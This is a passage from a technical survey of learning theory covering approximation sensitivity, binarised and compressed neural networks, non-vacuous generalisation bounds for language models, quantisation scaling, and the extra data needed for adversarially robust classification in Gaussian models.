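where length is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose that simplification changes 100 out of 10,000 labels and that the lists take only 1,000 different forms. Each list then has length 10, and the bound is 0.0037. The near-sparse argument would give 0.01. The number of clusters matters little, since squaring it to a million raises the bound only to 0.0053.

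For linear predictors with real-valued outputs, the complexity depends on how far A moves the weights. If every input has length at most one, the complexity is at most the largest distance between a weight vector and its simplified version, divided by √m. Rounding each of 10,000 weights to the nearest hundredth moves the vector by at most 0.5, so with 10,000 inputs the complexity is at most 0.005. The weights can be arbitrarily large, but the label bound is useful only if the simplified class also has low complexity.

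Estimates also converge faster if all sensitivities are small. Suppose simplifying any predictor in H changes at most 1% of its labels. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the allowance for an unlucky sample falls from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4.

These conditions are demanding because they apply to every predictor in H, not just the target. Turner and Kabán assume that the sizes in the near-sparse and clustered bounds stay below fixed constants as the sample grows, and conclude that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. For classifiers, this assumption limits the number of labels that simplification can change. But simplifying a predictor with a sensitivity of 1% changes about 100 labels out of 10,000 and about 10,000 out of a million. A fixed limit can therefore hold at every sample size only if every predictor in H has a sensitivity of zero, in which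 case H is no richer than H_A on the data. At a single sample size the condition is less extreme, but it still requires the whole class to be close to H_A.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Turner and Kabán's main application is to deep neural networks. Let H contain all networks of a given shape with L layers, |W| parameters, outputs of 0 or 1 and ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. The VC dimension of this class is of order |W| · L · log|W|, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that this is close to exact. Let A keep only the sign of each parameter, as in BinaryConnect. H_A then contains at most 2^|W| networks, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to |W|. The two complexities are therefore of order

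R(H): √(|W| · L · log|W| / m)

R(H_A): √(|W| / m)

The full class needs about L · log|W| times as many labels to bring both down to the same level. With L = 20 layers and |W| = 1 million parameters, this factor is about 280, ignoring constants. The resulting bound on the error of both networks contains the term 2√(|W|/m), which doesn't depend on depth.

The bound still depends on the number of parameters, which makes it useless at ordinary sample sizes. Turner and Kabán trained one of their networks, which has 88,701 parameters, on 10,132 images. With these numbers, the term 2√(|W|/m) is 5.9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 142 million labelled images.

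Removing depth from the bound doesn't require insensitivity, either. Computers commonly store each parameter in 32 bits, so the networks they can represent already form a finite class, with at most 2^(32|W|) members. The same calculation gives this class a bound without L, but with 32 times as many labels as for one-bit weights, because the number of labels in the bound is proportional to the number of bits per weight.

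Turner and Kabán's result for binarised networks uses no extra unlabelled data, but it relies on the structural condition from the previous section. Here, the condition holds if the number of training inputs whose label changes under binarisation stays constant as the training set grows. This is hard to satisfy. For example, suppose one unit outputs 1 when x − 0.1 is positive and another outputs 1 when x − 0.9 is positive. Their parameters have the same signs, so binarisation turns them into the same unit. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original units give different outputs on 80% of them, so binarisation must change at least 40% of the labels for one of the two. The condition therefore requires any two networks whose parameters have the same signs to give the same label to almost every input. Without the condition, the label term stays the same, but the general bound on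 the sensitivity class requires unlabelled inputs in proportion to |W| · L · log|W|.

Another form of rounding can also remove the dependence on the number of weights. *VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* (2021) studies networks in which an early layer passes on only k yes-or-no answers, and the later layers can compute any function of them. If the boundaries behind these answers vary in only r directions, they divide the inputs into a limited number of regions (at most 211 when k = 20 and r = 2), and the later layers can only give each region a label. A standard construction for computing any function of 20 answers uses more than 20 million weights, but these don't add to the VC dimension, which is of order k^r + dk log k, where d is the number of input attributes. With the same k and r and ten attributes, it is on the order of a thousand.

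### Simplicity or insensitivity?

If the target's sensitivity is zero, it gives the same answers as its simplified version on essentially every input. The learner can then ignore H and search H_A, as Turner and Kabán point out in an example with coarse rounding. If H consists of thresholds on a line, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A rounds each threshold to the nearest tenth, only 11 thresholds have zero sensitivity. A learner that takes the smallest example labelled 1 and rounds it down to a tenth finds the target exactly if an example lands in the tenth just above it. Because it has only 11 candidates to consider, this learner needs only 29 examples at δ = 0.05, whereas the simple learner for arbitrary thresholds needs 59 to get within 5%.

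Much the same is true of the second method when t is above zero. Suppose a learner simply picks the member of H_A that best fits the labels. By the lemma, H_A contains a predictor whose error is at most err(fₜ) + ρt, so this learner's error is at most

err(fₜ) + ρt + 2ρR(H_A)

plus an allowance for an unlucky sample. The penalty is half as large as before, and the learner has used no unlabelled data and measured no sensitivities. The saving in labels therefore comes from the simplicity of H_A and from the existence of a good predictor in it. Measuring sensitivity is useful for a different purpose, which is to ensure that the full-precision predictor is accurate too.

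Discarding sensitive predictors can save labels even when H_A is not simple. Let A raise every threshold by 0.05. The "simplified" thresholds are then as rich a class as the originals, so the second method saves no labels. But suppose again that no inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, while the rest are spread evenly on both sides. Requiring zero sensitivity rules out every threshold that falls among the inputs. It leaves only the thresholds in the gap that are at least 0.05 below its upper end, and those outside the range of the inputs. These can label the data in only three ways, so six labels are usually enough, as in the first section.

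Someone has to choose the operator A before seeing the data. Rounding to the nearest tenth leaves a threshold of 0.5 unchanged but moves one of 0.55, while rounding to the nearest odd multiple of 0.05 does the reverse. Every concept is insensitive to some operator. An operator that turned every predictor into the target would make the target perfectly insensitive and reduce H_A to a single member, but designing it would require knowing the target. Choosing A therefore means guessing which simple rules resemble the target, and it reduces the number of labels needed only if the guess is good.

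Low sensitivity can also fail to reduce the number of examples needed. In the earlier example of 10,000 single-attribute inputs, the sign of one weight decides each label. Binarising the weights does not change these signs, so every classifier without a zero weight has a sensitivity of zero, and the structural condition holds perfectly. But classifiers with weights of ±1 can label the inputs in every possible way, so the hardest targets still take about 23,000 examples to learn.

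Linear classifiers through the origin with n attributes have VC dimension n, and restricting their weights to ±1 does not lower it. However, *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* argues that the dimension with ±1 weights may depend on whether the inputs are continuous, 0 and 1, or −1 and +1. It also reports that, for binary inputs, atypical sets of inputs determine the dimension, so this worst-case measure may be a poor guide to ordinary data.

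Turner and Kabán proved only upper bounds, and they list lower bounds under the same structural conditions as an open question. In their 2022 preprint, *Approximability and Generalisation*, they wrote that low-sensitivity targets "require less labelled training data", given enough unlabelled data. In the 2023 paper, they changed this to "may require less", which fits the proofs better because upper bounds alone cannot show that other targets need more labels.

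They also suggest studying an adversary who controls A. Their current definition averages over inputs, so a predictor can have low sensitivity and still change its answer on every member of some rare group.

### The experiment

The 2023 paper includes a small experiment with binarised networks, which keep only the sign of each weight. The objective jumps when a weight crosses zero, so the usual training methods, which follow its slope, do not work. Turner and Kabán instead used an evolutionary algorithm that maintained 100 candidate networks and looked for good trade-offs between the binarised network's training error and the full network's sensitivity. They then picked the candidate whose binarised version did best on a separate validation set.

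One dataset consisted of points from two overlapping classes in the plane, one spread out horizontally and the other vertically. It had 600 points for training and validation and 300 for testing. The other was a set of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with 10,132 images for training, 2,533 for validation and 2,115 for testing. For comparison, Turner and Kabán trained a full-precision network of the same size in the usual way. The average test accuracies over five repetitions, with standard deviations, were:

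| Dataset | Binarised network | Its full-precision version | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 80.27% ± 1.67 | 80.13% ± 1.15 | 80.00% ± 1.01 |
| Zeros and ones | 99.89% ± 0.04 | 99.80% ± 0.12 | 99.91% ± 0.03 |

The binarised networks did about as well as their full-precision versions, as the theory predicts for networks of low sensitivity. On the digits, the largest gap in the table is about two images out of 2,115. Both tasks left little room for differences. In the other task, the two classes of points overlap, so no classifier can exceed about 81% accuracy if the stated spreads of 1 and 0.3 are standard deviations. The paper calls them variances, but the limit would then be 68%, below the accuracies it reports.

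Turner and Kabán also compared the candidates within a typical run. For the overlapping points, the candidate with the highest validation accuracy had relatively high training error and relatively low sensitivity. They take this as a sign that low sensitivity helped prevent overfitting. For the digits, the best candidate had the lowest training error.

The experiment does not test whether insensitive targets need fewer labels, because each dataset had only one target and one training size. A direct test would use targets that differ in sensitivity but come from the same class and have the same inputs, and compare how quickly the error falls as the number of training labels increases.

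## Large neural networks that survive compression

A trained neural network that stays accurate after quantisation (rounding its weights) or pruning (deleting most of them) has a much shorter description than its number of weights suggests. A network with a short description is unlikely to do much worse on new data than on its training data. Turner and Kabán's bound for binarised networks counts one bit per parameter for every network, whereas the bounds in this section depend on how far a particular trained network can be compressed.

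### Why a short description limits overfitting

Before seeing any data, choose a code that gives each network its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Let |h| be the length of the string for network h. For a single network fixed in advance, the true error exceeds the training error by more than √(ln(1/p)/(2m)) with probability at most p. Now set p = δ · 2^(−|h|) for each network. In a code of this kind, the numbers 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1, so the chance that any network at all exceeds its limit is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

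err(h) ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

The training method can search through any number of networks, as long as the one it returns has a short code. There are 2^60,000 ways to assign one of two labels to each of 60,000 inputs, and networks with 1,000-bit codes can produce at most 2^1,000 of those labelings. If one of these networks fits the true labels, the fit is very unlikely to be luck.

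Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to LeNet-5, a small network with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. At 32 bits per weight, its description takes 13.8 million bits and the bound exceeds 100%. They deleted all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values, which left 8.1 KiB, or about 66,000 bits. Adding random noise to the remaining weights hardly changed the accuracy, so part of this description was irrelevant detail. Subtracting that part gave an effective size of 6.23 KiB, or about 51,000 bits.

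If such a network makes no training errors, the calculation from the first section gives a sharper bound. Setting the chance of a perfect fit, (1 − ε)^m, equal to δ · 2^(−|h|) gives

ε = 1 − e^(−(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m)

With 51,000 bits, 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the exponent is −0.59 and the error is at most 45%. Without the allowance for noise, the bound would be 54%. Zhou and colleagues give a bound of 46%, which does not assume a perfect fit.

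The bound is non-vacuous because it guarantees a lower error than the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. It is also very loose, since networks like LeNet-5 misclassify only about 1% of new digits. By the same formula, guaranteeing an error of 5% would take about 690,000 labelled images at the effective size and 186 million at the original size. Compression greatly reduces the number of labels required for the guarantee, but in practice the network needs far fewer than either number.

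For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reduced the compressed network size on MNIST to 0.38 KB and the error bound to 11.55%, but lowered the ImageNet bound only to 94.1%.

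### The compressed network and the original

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, traced compressibility to noise stability and illustrated this with linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.1. If each weight is set to zero with probability 92% and the remaining weights are multiplied by 12.5, about 800 weights remain, and the classifier's output on an input of length one typically changes by about 0.034. The wide margin makes the classifier compressible because an output at least 0.1 from zero usually keeps its sign after a change of this size.

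Noise added at one layer of a deep image classifier, at 10% of the size of the layer's input, faded rapidly as it passed through the later layers. Errors from compressing a layer should therefore fade too. By one measure of compressibility, a layer with 2.36 million weights had an effective count of about 23,000, although some early layers did not compress at all. These counts leave out constants and the dependence on depth, so they show where the network is compressible but don't give a usable error guarantee.

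The bound from Arora and colleagues applies only to the compressed network, and the bound from Zhou and colleagues applies to the compressed network with random noise added to its weights. Neither bound applies to the original network, because the original and compressed networks could agree on every training image and still disagree on new ones.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, extended the guarantee from the compressed network to the original. Their bound adds together the original network's training error, the complexity of the compressed class, and a term for the difference between the two networks. They controlled that difference by considering only pairs of networks whose outputs are close, which can be a much smaller set, because the obvious approach brings back the complexity of the original class. If the weight matrices are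 nearly low rank, the main term grows with the number of units instead of the number of weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means thousands instead of a million, ignoring other factors.

The result requires the trained network to come from a class in which every network is compressible. If the class contains every network of the given shape, the bound can again depend on the number of weights. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) also extends Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original, uncompressed network.

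Bazinet and colleagues point out that Suzuki and colleagues' bound depends on constants that nobody can compute. Their own method gives a numerical bound for the original network by measuring how much it disagrees with a simple network on unlabelled inputs. The original's complexity doesn't enter the calculation, so it can be arbitrarily large if the simple network imitates the original closely.

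### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The token that actually comes next serves as the label, so ordinary text needs no separate labeling. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

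Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one example. They trained only a small number of parameters to keep each model's description short enough for a non-vacuous bound, but the resulting models wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on one another, but a bound of the same form still holds if each prediction is judged given the text before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the models no longer needed such extreme compression. For versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits, they guaranteed that the model's first choice of token is wrong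 at most 47.5% of the time with 7 billion parameters and at most 58.3% with 70 billion.

The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long. At 2 bits per parameter, the square-root term is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. Both guarantees apply to new continuations of text from the dataset, not to entirely new text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, linked generalisation more directly to quantisation. Their bound on the loss is

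training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Here V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss when someone rounds the weights to b bits each, so it plays a role similar to approximation sensitivity. The complexity C is almost exactly

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

for N parameters and D training tokens. The bound covers the rounded model, after mixing in a small chance of every token so that no single loss can be enormous.

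In a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the extra terms add about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If developers keep this ratio as they build larger models, C stays the same for a fixed number of bits per parameter, while Σ and the quantisation gap shrink.

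Finzi and colleagues measured this on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4-bit weights. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved with size, but Σ and the quantisation gap together accounted for only a fraction of a nat. The largest term, C ln V, was about 1.5 nats at every size. Tolerance to rounding therefore helps mainly by allowing fewer bits. If a model worked equally well with 2-bit weights, C ln V would be halved.

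### Short descriptions without rounding

Instead of rounding, *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gets a short description by recording how the model learned. A teacher model trains on real text, while a student trains on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates many batches of text and the teacher picks one, so that the chosen batch resembles the teacher's own output. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the batches, so the description needs to record only the teacher's choices.

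The number of bits needed to record each choice depends on how much the two models disagree. If they agree completely, recording a whole batch of choices takes only a few bits, however unpredictable the text. For models trained at the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the total came to roughly 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 would reduce the largest term from 1.5 nats to about 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report bounds for the student that are the tightest yet for models with billions of parameters, tighter than 4-bit quantisation would give even if rounding caused no loss.

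The length of this description doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and the student's weights need not tolerate rounding. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. Its architecture, random seed and examples describe it completely, but rounding its weights could never produce such a short description. A network can therefore contain little information and still be sensitive to rounding.

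*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to models that learn from automatically checked answers. The usual proofs assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, but here the model's behaviour affects the data it learns from. The bounds again rely on aggressive compression, using TinyLoRA, a very compact form of fine-tuning.

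### Rounding loss and the amount of training data

If tolerance to rounding went hand in hand with good generalisation, one might expect more training data to improve both. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found the opposite. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights afterwards and measured how much the loss increased. The increase was approximately

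constant × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where P is the number of bits per weight after rounding and a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the data. Since a and b were similar, the increase depended mostly on the number of tokens per parameter. At high enough ratios, further training improved the original model but made its rounded version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data store more information in their weights, so that rounding destroys more of it.

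In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) attribute most of this effect to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the loss from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens, and increased sharply only when the learning rate fell.

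They then trained their own models with 160 million parameters on 12 to 100 billion tokens. When they kept the learning rate constant until a final reduction, the loss from rounding was about the same for every amount of data. When they lowered the learning rate gradually, as Kumar and colleagues had, this loss grew with the data, as it had in the earlier study. In a smaller model with 70 million parameters, it grew slowly even with the constant rate, so the amount of data may still have some effect. The falling learning rate may also explain why one of the Pythia models did not quantise properly, since it was the only one that Finzi and colleagues took from the very end of training. They too suspected the learning rate.

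A network that loses more from rounding can still have a better generalisation guarantee if it is trained on enough data, because its weights then don't need further rounding. If developers train a model on 1,000 tokens per parameter and keep its weights at 16 bits, C in Finzi and colleagues' formula is 0.011, and the terms C ln V and √(2C) together add only 0.27 nats to the bound. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 16-bit weights would make these terms add about 7 nats.

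Rounding during training can affect what the network learns. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses rounding whose errors are proportional to the size of the numbers. It proves an upper bound on the trained model's error in which this rounding acts like a smaller training set and adds some further error. Training at low precision may therefore require more data to reach the same accuracy.

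### Changing the target instead of the network

None of these measurements shows that the target is sensitive. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the target was the distribution of next tokens in ordinary text, which stayed the same as they added data; only the learned networks changed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found pairs of training runs with the same architecture, the same data and similar final losses in which rounding did less damage to the network trained at the higher learning rate. Both networks in each pair had the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference.

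A few experiments change the target. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing various shares of the labels with random ones. They kept the architecture and number of images fixed. Every network fitted its training labels perfectly and survived the deletion of half its weights. When they deleted more, accuracy on the training labels fell faster for networks trained on a larger share of random labels. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a learning method that overfits must, on average, produce networks with long descriptions, because the networks have to store information about individual training examples.

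Lotfi and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on random number sequences and on sequences generated by short formulas. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much faster than the formulaic ones.

Random labels differ from sensitive ones, though, because they contain no rule to learn, so no number of training labels would help a network predict new ones. Parity is very sensitive to bit flips, but it has a short description and needs few labels. These experiments also measured how well the trained networks compress, not how many labels they needed to reach a given error.

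The direct test described in the previous section would vary only the target's sensitivity. Researchers could generate many random networks of one architecture, measure how often rounding changes each network's labels, and choose as targets some networks for which it changes 1% of the labels and others for which it changes 20%. They would then label the same 10,000 inputs with each target, train a new network on those labels, and measure its standard error on fresh inputs.

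The two groups of targets would need similar shares of positive labels, because a target that gives almost every input the same label is both insensitive and easy to learn. They would also need descriptions of similar length, or any difference in error could be due to simplicity rather than insensitivity. If the networks trained on the 1% targets still had clearly lower error, that would be evidence that insensitive targets need fewer labels, at least for that architecture and training method. Rounding the newly trained networks too would show whether insensitive targets tend to produce insensitive predictors.

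## Two Gaussian classes and an adversary

A learner that must return an insensitive predictor can need more data, even when the target is insensitive. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, one labelled example is enough to reach a standard error of 1%, but the number needed to reach a robust error of 1% grows roughly with the square root of the number of attributes.

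In this section, d is the number of attributes, n is the number of training examples, and ε is the size of the adversary's perturbation, not the acceptable error.

### An insensitive target

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ* + σg

where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, σ is the amount of noise, and g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The inputs form two round clouds, one centred at θ* and the other at −θ*. The adversary can change every attribute of an input by up to ε, and a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the original label.

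Suppose there are d = 100 million attributes, σ = 50, ε = 0.25, and every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1. A single attribute is almost useless, because its sign matches that of its class average only 50.8% of the time. But together the attributes determine the label almost perfectly. The best rule adds the attributes with weights θ* and predicts the sign of the total. For a positive input, this total averages 100 million, with a standard deviation of σ√d = 500,000.

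The adversary does the most damage by moving each attribute against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is εd, or 25 million. The average score is still 75 million, 150 standard deviations above zero, so the target's robust error is practically zero. The two definitions of robust error agree here because the attack almost never changes the target's classification.

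The same holds for every θ* the model allows, since the absolute values of the coordinates of a vector of length √d add up to at most d. So knowing that the target is insensitive rules out no candidates.

### What one example can do

The simplest learner takes one labelled example and uses y₁x₁ as its weights. These weights equal θ* plus noise of size 50 in every coordinate, which is 50 times the size of the signal. On a fresh positive input, the score averages 100 million. Its standard deviation is about σ²√d, or 25 million, because the noise in the weights multiplies the noise in the input. The average is therefore four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier mislabels about 0.003% of inputs. By the same calculation, the standard (non-adversarial) error stays below 1% for any σ up to about 65.

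This is far better than a margin bound would suggest. If the inputs are scaled to length one, a typical input is only 0.02 from the true boundary, so the perceptron bound would require about 50,000 examples to reach an error of 5%. Schmidt and colleagues point out that margin bounds greatly overestimate how many examples standard learning needs in this model, and so hide the gap between standard and robust learning.

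But the one-example classifier is extremely sensitive. Its weights have an average absolute value of about 40, so the adversary can shift the score by about a billion, ten times the signal, by changing every attribute by 0.25. This makes the robust error practically 100%. Each change is 1/200 of the noise in that attribute, but all 100 million changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 125,000.

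The geometry explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. The centre of each cloud is 10,000 from the true boundary. The learned weights are almost 89 degrees from θ*, and the boundary they define passes within 200 of each centre. Ordinary noise moves an input about 50 toward or away from this learned boundary, so few inputs cross it. The adversary can move an input about 2,000 toward it, which is enough to push most inputs across.

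### Averaging away the noise

More examples reduce the noise in the weights. If the learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n examples, the noise in each weight falls from σ to σ/√n, while the signal stays the same. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) use this to derive the gap by hand in their lecture notes, *Kernels, Data & Physics*. As long as the noise is still much larger than 1, the two quantities to compare are

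signal: d

adversary's shift: about 0.8 · ε · d · σ/√n

where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The signal is larger only if n is more than about 0.64ε²σ². In the example, σ is half the fourth root of d, which turns this into 0.16ε²√d, or 100 examples.

A more exact calculation gives a robust error of about 75% with 100 examples, 12% with 110 and just under 1% with 117. The error falls abruptly because the adversary shifts nearly every score by the same amount. If the number of attributes rises to a trillion and σ remains half the fourth root of d, the average needs about 10,500 examples, while one example still gives a standard error of 0.003%.

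Knowing something about θ* can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If the learner knew that θ* has the same value throughout each block of 117 neighbouring attributes, it could average a single example within each block, which would reduce the noise as much as averaging 117 examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into a model could help in the same way.

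### The theorem and its constants

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the average of n examples has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and

n ≥ 64ε²√d

For smaller ε, a single example is enough. They also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm, including those that return non-linear predictors. If the coordinates of θ* are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, then the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

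n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

Always predicting +1 gives a robust error of 50%, so with this few examples, no algorithm does noticeably better than ignoring the input. When σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), the number of examples needed is therefore between order ε²√d/log d and order ε²√d.

The constants matter even with 100 million attributes. At ε = 0.25, the upper bound is 40,000 examples, but it applies only when σ is at most about 3.1. With so little noise, the adversary can remove only about two thirds of the one-example classifier's signal, so one example is enough. The lower bound at this σ is only 0.004 examples, and if σ is kept at d^(1/4)/32, it does not exceed one example until there are about 16 trillion attributes. With σ = 50, however, the lower bound at 100 million attributes is about 1.06 examples, which proves that no algorithm can learn robustly from a single example.

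### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound depends on what a learner can know about θ* after seeing n examples. Since θ* is random, the learner has a best estimate μ, with equal uncertainty in every direction. Given these examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian distribution centred at μ, and a new negative input follows one with the same spread centred at −μ.

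If every coordinate of μ is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero. Any predictor's error rates on the perturbed positive and negative inputs therefore add up to 100%, so its robust error is at least 50%.

The last step is to find how large the coordinates of μ are. Their typical size is √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d normal variables is about √(2 ln d) times that, which is where the logarithm comes from. With one example and σ = 50, a typical coordinate is 0.02 and the largest of 100 million is about 0.12, well below 0.25. With four examples, the largest is usually about 0.23. Schmidt and colleagues' more precise version of the bound then gives an expected robust error of at least 48% for every algorithm.

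This adversary uses one perturbation for all positive inputs and the opposite one for all negative inputs. The same pair works against every algorithm trained on the same examples, so the adversary doesn't need to know which predictor the learner chose. The result therefore also applies when there is no adversary but the class averages shift by up to ε in each attribute between training and use.

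### Binary attributes

A small change to the model can remove the gap. In Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, every attribute and every coordinate of θ* is either +1 or −1. Each attribute independently equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ* with probability ½ + τ. With 100 million attributes and τ = 0.01, each attribute matches its class 51% of the time. The one-example classifier's score averages 40,000 with a standard deviation of about 10,000, so its standard error is again about 0.003%.

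Linear classifiers are as fragile here as in the Gaussian model. An adversary that can change each attribute by 0.01 can shift the one-example score by a million. Averaging about 500 examples restores robustness at this ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to linear classifiers needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. Since no linear classifier has low robust error when ε is above 3τ, the interesting values of ε are of order d^(−1/4), and the lower bound is again of order √d/log d.

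A non-linear predictor needs no extra examples for robustness if it replaces each attribute with its sign before computing the score. A change of less than 1 cannot turn +1 into a negative number or −1 into a positive one, so this step recovers the original attributes. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one example is enough for any ε below 1. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on nearly black-and-white digits than on colour photographs. In the Gaussian model, attributes have no gap between their possible values, and the lower bound shows that no preprocessing can remove the need for extra examples.

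The saving depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. Flipping an attribute from +1 to −1 changes the one-example score by 2, so flipping 20,000 of the 100 million attributes can cancel the average score. The target can withstand nearly a million flips. Taking signs protects the one-example classifier against small changes to every attribute, but it is still much more sensitive than the target to flips in a few attributes.

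### Unlabelled inputs close the gap in labels

The extra examples in the Gaussian model only average out noise. Unlabelled inputs can do this too if the learner can guess their labels, and the classifier trained on one example guesses well. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019) independently analysed this approach, called self-training. The learner trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to fresh inputs, and then averages those inputs as if the pseudo-labels were correct.

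With σ = 50, about one pseudo-label in 30,000 is wrong, so the learner needs one labelled example and about 117 unlabelled inputs to bring its robust error below 1%.

Self-training can work even with a poor first classifier. With σ = 100, a classifier trained on one labelled example has a standard error of 16%. When it labels new inputs, each correctly labelled input contributes θ* to the average and each wrongly labelled one contributes −θ*, so the signal shrinks to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of its original size. Its direction stays the same, and rescaling a linear classifier's weights does not change its predictions. Reducing the noise in proportion to the signal takes 1/0.68², or about 2.1, times as many inputs. A learner with correct labels would need about 520 examples here, while self-training needs one labelled example and about 1,120 unlabelled inputs.

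The first classifier uses only one direction of each input, so only noise along that direction affects the pseudo-labels and could bias the average. Noise in the 99,999,999 perpendicular directions is unrelated to the pseudo-labels and averages out as before. If the first classifier were no more accurate than chance, the signals would cancel and self-training would fail.

Carmon and colleagues' theorem covers problems in which standard learning takes more than one example. They set σ to (n₀d)^(1/4), so that n₀ labels are enough for a standard error of at most one third. With fully labelled data, a robust error of 0.1% then takes at most

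4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples

and self-training achieves the same with

n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones

provided that ε²√(d/n₀) is above some constant. For n₀ = 1, ε = 0.25 and 100 million attributes, the formulas give 2,500 labelled examples in one case, and one labelled plus 180,000 unlabelled in the other. Most of this 72-fold difference is caution in the proof, which allows for the signal shrinking to a sixth of its size. That alone multiplies the number of inputs by 36.

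Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%, under the same limits on noise as Schmidt and colleagues. Zhai, Cai and colleagues proved a similar result, also in 2019, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. Robustness still requires more inputs in this model, but the extra ones don't need labels. The one label is necessary because unlabelled inputs can reveal the line through the two centres but not which centre belongs to the positive class. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues also report gains in robustness from unlabelled photographs.

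Unlabelled collections often contain irrelevant inputs, which Carmon and colleagues modelled as pure noise centred at zero. If only a share α of the inputs is relevant, the signal in the average is further multiplied by α, so the total number of inputs must grow by a factor of 1/α². With 10% relevant inputs, the learner needs 100 times as many inputs as it would if all were relevant, and ten times as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training cannot reduce this requirement by more than a constant factor.

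*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap between standard and robust learning to a more general family of Gaussian models.

### The best robust classifier and its learning rate

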